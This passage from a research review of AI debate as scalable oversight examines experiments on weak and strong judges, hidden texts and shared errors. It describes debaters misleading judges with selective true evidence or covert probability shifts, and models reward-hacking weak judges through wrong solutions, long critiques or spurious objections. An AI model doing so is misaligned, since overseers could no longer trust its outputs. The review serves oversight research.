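This is 77% when *q* is 10% and 97% when *q* is 90%. A layperson reading about surgery for 20 minutes is probably closer to a *q* of 10%. The suggestions did little to change that, since experts thought only 39% of the ones for GPT-4's wrong answers would help a layperson find the truth.

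A debate judge reasons the same way when treating an opponent's silence as a sign that a claim is true. An opponent who has read the whole source and wants to win should have a much higher *q* than the freelancers had. This is an argument for debate, but Recchia and colleagues did not test it, because their participants could look things up and nobody argued against GPT-4.

An earlier experiment of theirs came closer to debate. People who could chat with GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 69% of similar questions correctly, significantly fewer than the 75% the model got right alone. Another group, who also read one argument from the model for each answer, got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Reading both sides may have prevented some mistakes, but it did not make people more accurate than the model.

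Hiding the model's answer from the judge would be the simplest remedy, but it may not be enough when the judge can guess the answer. A judge asked whether an AI system is safe, for instance, knows what the system would say, and perhaps what the company that built it hopes to hear. Recchia and colleagues recommend that experimenters sometimes show judges the model's answer first, to see whether a method of oversight still works. They also recommend comparing each method with a baseline of simply believing the model, which is too easy to beat if the model is wrong half the time.

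### Correct verdicts that leave a false impression

Even a judge who reaches the correct verdict can come away with a false belief about something else.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this has plenty of evidence to choose from. If that debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, it can pick the evidence that suggests this. Each item is true and the verdict is correct, but a judge who has seen only this selection may blame the maintenance crew, though the debate was never about the cause. The opponent has little reason to object, because correcting the judge about the maintenance would not help it argue that the bridge is safe.

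Holland and colleagues analyse this for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which a debater states a probability for every step of a long calculation. The debater can shift every probability slightly up or down, depending on the answer to a second question that nobody is debating. The shift must stay below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is about 150*K* and *K* limits how far small shifts can move the final result. The debater's chance of winning then hardly changes. The information that the transcript reveals about the second question grows at least in proportion to

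$$\Delta^2\,T$$

until nothing is left to reveal, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* the number of steps. With *K* = 1, the largest safe shift is about 0.04 percentage points, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after 5.8 million steps. In an ordinary debate of a few hundred words, choosing which true facts to mention is a far quicker way to influence the judge.

The theorems show that a winning debater can convey additional information, but not that this information misleads anyone. Holland and colleagues mention distorting the judge's beliefs only as another goal a debater might have, and they report no experiments.

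One remedy is to let the opponent object when the stated probabilities have been off in the same direction, on average, over the last *W* steps. A debater who shifts every probability by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more then wins at most once in 150 debates, while a correct debater who doesn't shift them still wins at least 60% of the time. Catching the largest shift that was safe without this rule takes a window of 256 steps, and catching a shift half that size takes 1,024. The check requires numbers, so it has no direct equivalent for quotes. A judge who wants to know why the bridge is damaged could hold a separate debate on that question, which would give an opponent a reason to dispute the claim about maintenance.

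### Errors that both debaters share

An opponent can expose a false claim only if it recognizes the claim as false. Two copies of the same model are equally persuasive, but they may misread the same sentence in the same way. Neither would then object when the other relied on that misreading, and the judge would see both sides agree on the point.

Suppose a debater misreads its source on 10% of the claims it makes, and the opponent disputes each of these unless it has misread the same passage. If the two make their mistakes independently, the opponent misses one misreading in ten, and about 1% of undisputed claims are false. If the opponent shares half of the misreadings, about 5% are false. If it shares all of them, 10% are false, and the opponent's silence tells the judge nothing. (This ignores opponents who wrongly dispute true claims.)

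The experiments with stories are badly suited to measuring mistakes that both debaters share. The experimenter always gives one debater the correct answer, so the two can never agree on a wrong one, though they can still share a mistake about a detail. The closest category in the error table is flawed questions, which contributed to 3 of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debates. Some of these questions assumed something false about the story, and others had a plainly wrong answer marked as correct.

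In practice, an AI system would usually supply both answers, and both could be wrong. If both are, a judge who has to pick one will be wrong whatever the debaters say. Allowing the verdict "neither" helps only if the debate gives the judge a reason to use it.

Using two different models as debaters should make shared errors less common, unless both have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. But one debater is then more likely to be stronger than the other, and Radhakrishnan's judge was much less accurate when the stronger debater had the wrong answer. An overseer may have to choose between evenly matched debaters and debaters that make different mistakes.

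The fact-checker must be independent too. In the experiment with invented continents, it was a copy of the debaters, so it could have confirmed a misreading that they shared. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem in their revision experiments by scoring the results with a program instead of a second judge. They point out that if a second judge had made the same errors as the first, it would have counted those errors as improvements.

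The judge can't detect errors that both debaters accept, however carefully the judge listens. Someone with access to the source can look for these errors by checking a random sample of the undisputed claims. If 5% of those claims are false, a sample of about 60 will include at least one false claim 95% of the time.

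## Does success with hidden evidence carry over to less able judges?

Teena's judge only needed to learn when Eddie talks about isotopes, and a quote was enough for that. A less able judge has a harder problem, because a debater can't supply the ability to follow an argument. Suppose a debater objects that the fourth step of a proof doesn't follow from the third. The judge can already read both steps, so quoting them gives it no new information, and it still has to understand why the fourth step fails.

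Most of the favourable results for debate come from experiments in which the judge could not see the story being debated. If debate succeeded in those experiments mainly by giving the judge missing facts, it may do little for an overseer who has all the facts but cannot reason well enough about them.

### Nine tasks, three of them with a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In three tasks, the debaters had a text the judge could not see. These texts were the QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, and experts' explanations of the answers to very hard science questions from the GPQA collection. In five other tasks, the judge and debaters saw the same material. These covered general knowledge, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, and the GPQA questions again, this time without the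 explanations. The ninth was MMMU, with the images visible to everyone.

The debaters were two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, through GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Since the consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time, the naive baseline is the harder test:

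| Judge | Debate compared with naive baseline, text hidden | Debate compared with naive baseline, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the text was hidden, debate helped three of the four judges, but all four did even better when they could read the text. When nothing was hidden, debate helped only GPT-3.5, and one p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was as able as the debaters, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from any debate. The relevant cases are therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, for which the benefit was small or absent. On the questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference.

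The logic task shows how a judge can fail through lack of ability. Each question states some facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and asks what follows from them. Both answers come with a chain of reasoning, but in the wrong one "is" and "is not" are swapped. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong chain. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often even though the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. In the debate about Tangier, by contrast, the honest debater never presented the line that would have settled the question.

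On the tasks with a hidden text, the judge was more accurate when stronger models debated. On the other text tasks, where nothing was hidden, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy hardly varied with their strength. Telling judges to reason step by step before deciding either had no effect or tended to make them worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge then relies on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

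Two features of the experiment may have put debate at a disadvantage. Developers train models to answer questions directly but rarely to judge debates, so the naive baseline tests the judge on a familiar task. The debaters were not trained for their task either, and the theory's guarantees apply only to debaters who have learned to win. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic for these reasons, but conceded that they had not found the strong advantage over the naive baseline that they would have counted as good evidence.

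### When the model chooses its side

An AI system in use would normally defend its own answer. To imitate this without running new debates, Kenton and colleagues asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then looked at how the judge had treated the side that matched its answer. They call these versions open debate and open consultancy. The model answered correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

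In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were somewhat less likely to accept a right answer and much more likely to reject a wrong one. This lowered overall accuracy on the questions with a hidden text, because the model was right so often that the right answers judges newly rejected outnumbered the wrong ones they newly caught. A developer who trains a model on the verdicts might still accept lower accuracy in order to catch more wrong answers, since training would reinforce any errors the judge accepted.

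### When does a critic help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a preprint from May 2026, tests the open version with newer models and gives both sides more freedom. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, chooses whether to agree. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. A program can check the answers to both.

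| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debaters and judge solving alone | Gain of debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
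| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than a judge who saw only the solution. In the other two pairs the critic did no better, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. The gap in solving ability between critic and judge does not explain where debate helped, because the smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap than the larger one and gained nothing.

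The judges also behaved differently. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the pairs that gained, it had done so in 78% to 100% of cases. gpt-oss did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one, tending to summarize what the critic had said instead of checking it. The experiment cannot show which condition matters more, because it included only five pairs and both conditions failed together in two of them.

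The gains in the table are in macro-F1, and readers of the preprint objected to this measure. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of solutions with that verdict that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that receive it. The two combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the same score for the verdict "incorrect". It can be higher for a judge who divides its verdicts more evenly, even if that judge is no more accurate. Suppose half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. The one who says "correct" half the time scores 0.50, and the one who says it 90% of the time scores about 0.40, although both are right equally often. Consultancy pushes judges towards "correct", so macro-F1 could have exaggerated debate's advantage. In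 reply, the researchers reported plain accuracy, which debate raised by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points in the three successful pairs, a smaller advantage than under macro-F1.

A more serious objection for this question is that the critic may agree with the proposer and is never asked to mislead the judge. One reader thought this was closer to an elaborate grading procedure than to debate, and the researchers accepted that their format isn't adversarial. The experiment therefore tests whether a weak judge benefits from a stronger model's second opinion, but it can't show whether a critic arguing for the wrong verdict would mislead the judge.

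A further test from the preprint gives some reason for concern. The researchers kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and replaced the judge with a copy of the stronger debater model:

| What the judge saw besides the problem | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and consultant's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
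| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one without a critic but no better with one, so debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to about 3. A simpler prompt for the weaker judge, without instructions to be suspicious, also cut the lead, to 7 points. The most natural explanation is that any judge who has read a critique does about as well as the critic. In the successful pairs, the judges' scores were within three points of the critics'. This works very well when the critic is honest and better informed, but a judge that follows the critic this closely may also follow a dishonest one.

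With hidden stories, Arnesen and colleagues found that reading two separate cases, one for each answer, gave most of the benefit of debate. A second case did not help in the same way when judges could see the whole problem. Adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended its own solution, left the stronger of two judges no better off and made the weaker one worse. The designs differ, since these two consultants could agree with each other. But a second selection of quotes also gives a blind judge new facts, whereas a judge who already has the whole problem needs someone to find the error.

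### Letting the experts settle it between themselves

A weak judge who struggles to decide between two experts might do better if the experts first tried to resolve their disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, tests this idea, which it borrows from mediation. Two models read each other's arguments and look for the premise or step that causes their disagreement. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge gets the whole exchange.

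The test used 620 very hard questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one had been right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Average accuracy over all the combinations was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate cases, no discussion | 57.0% |
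| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always believing the stronger of the two models | 64.6% |

The average gain over debate is 12.9 percentage points, though it was 4.3 with the first pair of models and 21.3 with the second. The more informative result is that these judges did no better than chance after a debate, even though they saw the full question and read five turns of argument from each side. Chance was 50%, because one of the two models was always right. The judges were more accurate when they read two cases that did not respond to each other.

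It is less clear that the collaborative method improves oversight. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then endorsed their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the experts were in effect making the decisions. An overseer who knew which model was stronger could have skipped the discussion and been right slightly more often, although with the second pair the discussion was more accurate than the better model, at 67.6% to 64.9%.

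The method assumes honest experts, as does the collaboration that Chen and colleagues proposed. The paper argues that debate is equally vulnerable to dishonest models, but debate is at least designed for the case where one side is dishonest. Collaboration's advantage also depended on the judge being weak. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with collaboration than with debate, while two stronger tiers did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate.

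### People gained from debate and most models did not

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study in which non-experts judged debates on topics such as mirror life. One question concerned American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s. The true claim was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose a claim, read one debate, and chose again.

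Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The 16-point gain is slightly weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and a debate that merely made people doubt their first answer would have moved them towards 50%. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups is also weak evidence. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with so few people a nine-point difference would arise by chance about one time in four.

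Among five leading models that judged the same debates without any planted belief, only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate, rising from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which could be chance, and the others stayed level or fell. Three small open models did worse after reading the debates. Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human overseers and doubtful for weaker AI ones. But the leading models had probably learned the relevant facts in training and started at about 85% accuracy or more, so they had little room to improve, while the people started near chance. They also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, the human result is evidence about judges who lack information.

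That explanation still doesn't fit the small models well. Gemma-3-4B had room to improve but got much worse, apparently because it lacked ability. Similarly, Gemma 7B gained nothing in 2024, even from debates about hidden texts.

### Training against a weaker judge

All of these experiments used models without training them further. But debate is meant to train models, and a judge that seems adequate before training may fail once a model has spent thousands of steps learning what convinces the judge. In this failure, called reward hacking, the model's reward goes up while its work gets worse.

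In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate with a less able judge on mathematics problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.) A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that and soon passed it. In the debate version, a critic with the same weights as the solver argued that the solution was wrong. If the judge accepted the solution in six votes out of eight, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

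Without the critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than this small gain of two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

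This is the best evidence so far that debate can help with a lack of ability as such, but the result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. When the critic could write as much as it liked, its critiques grew longer and it soon won almost every debate, because length swayed the judge. The researchers expect that without some such restriction, debaters will hack the judge by default, and they report that the critic in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues did learn to win with spurious objections. The solver hacked a still weaker judge faster, but letting the solver answer the critic made up for this. Replies had not improved the verdicts in the May preprint, where the critics were not trained to win.

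### Do hidden texts make debate look better than it is?

Debate may have succeeded in the earlier experiments mainly because it passed facts to the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* calls missing information "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry". Considerable evidence supports this sceptical reading. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best when they saw quotes without arguments. In 2024, debate's advantage over the naive baseline shrank or vanished when judge and debaters saw the same material. A judge who cannot see the evidence can also rely on a program to verify quotes, but no tool can verify a step of reasoning unless someone has formalized it.

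But comparing the two kinds of task only by improvement over the naive baseline is not entirely fair, because debate will nearly always do better where the judge cannot see the evidence. A judge without the story starts near 50%, so almost any useful information produces a large gain. If a judge with the whole problem starts at 80%, as may happen, a debate that leaves the judge at 76% looks harmful, though the same result would be a large gain for a judge without the story.

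A blind judge needs some ability to draw conclusions from the evidence each side chooses to quote, and Gemma 7B apparently had too little, so the blind judge's task is not simply the easier one. The experiments with hidden texts therefore isolate a real part of oversight, which even a very able overseer will face when it cannot see the evidence.

These experiments suggest that debate can help a competent judge who lacks the text, but they cannot show that it helps a judge who lacks the skill to assess the arguments. The evidence on less able judges consists of a modest gain in training on mathematics, gains for some pairs of models with a cooperative critic, and several failures. Theorists have designed protocols such as prover-estimator debate partly to break hard arguments into steps a judge can follow, but none of the experiments above used them.

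### Varying both gaps on the same questions

One experiment could distinguish the two readings, which predict different results. Its questions would require both a document and several steps of reasoning about it, such as whether a tenant may end a lease in May, given three clauses that refer to each other. An able judge and a weak judge, ideally models from the same family, would each answer with and without the document, and with and without a debate.

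Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weak judge gets 50% right with nothing, 65% with only the lease, and 65% with only a debate. The debate is then as good as reading the lease. The decisive test is to give the weak judge both. If it still gets 65%, the debate supplied only the clauses, but if it gets 80%, the debate also helped the judge reason about them. Comparing this with the able judge's results shows whether any such gain is specific to weak judges or would come from a second look at the question.

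Another condition, which would be easy to add, is to have a neutral program give the blind judge the three clauses without any argument. If that works as well as the debate, the debaters' arguments contributed nothing.

Parts of this design already exist. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used GPQA questions with and without a hidden explanation. They also tested judges who could read the explanation, but not in a debate. Those explanations would be a poor choice for the full experiment because they state the answer, which leaves a weak judge little to work out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* changed the judge and kept the transcripts fixed, which is the right way to vary ability, but it did not hide the problem from the judge.

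Fixed transcripts have a drawback when the experiment varies whether the judge can see the hidden text. Debaters write differently for a judge who can look things up, and a bluff that works on a judge who can't see the lease would be foolish if the judge could read it. The experimenter would therefore also want new debates for each condition, with debaters who know what the judge can see.

The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If accuracies are around 70% and the verdicts are independent, it would need about 630 questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two gains. Asking every judge the same questions would reduce that number somewhat. Each task in 2024 had 128 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points either way on such a difference, so a single task could easily miss a ten-point difference.
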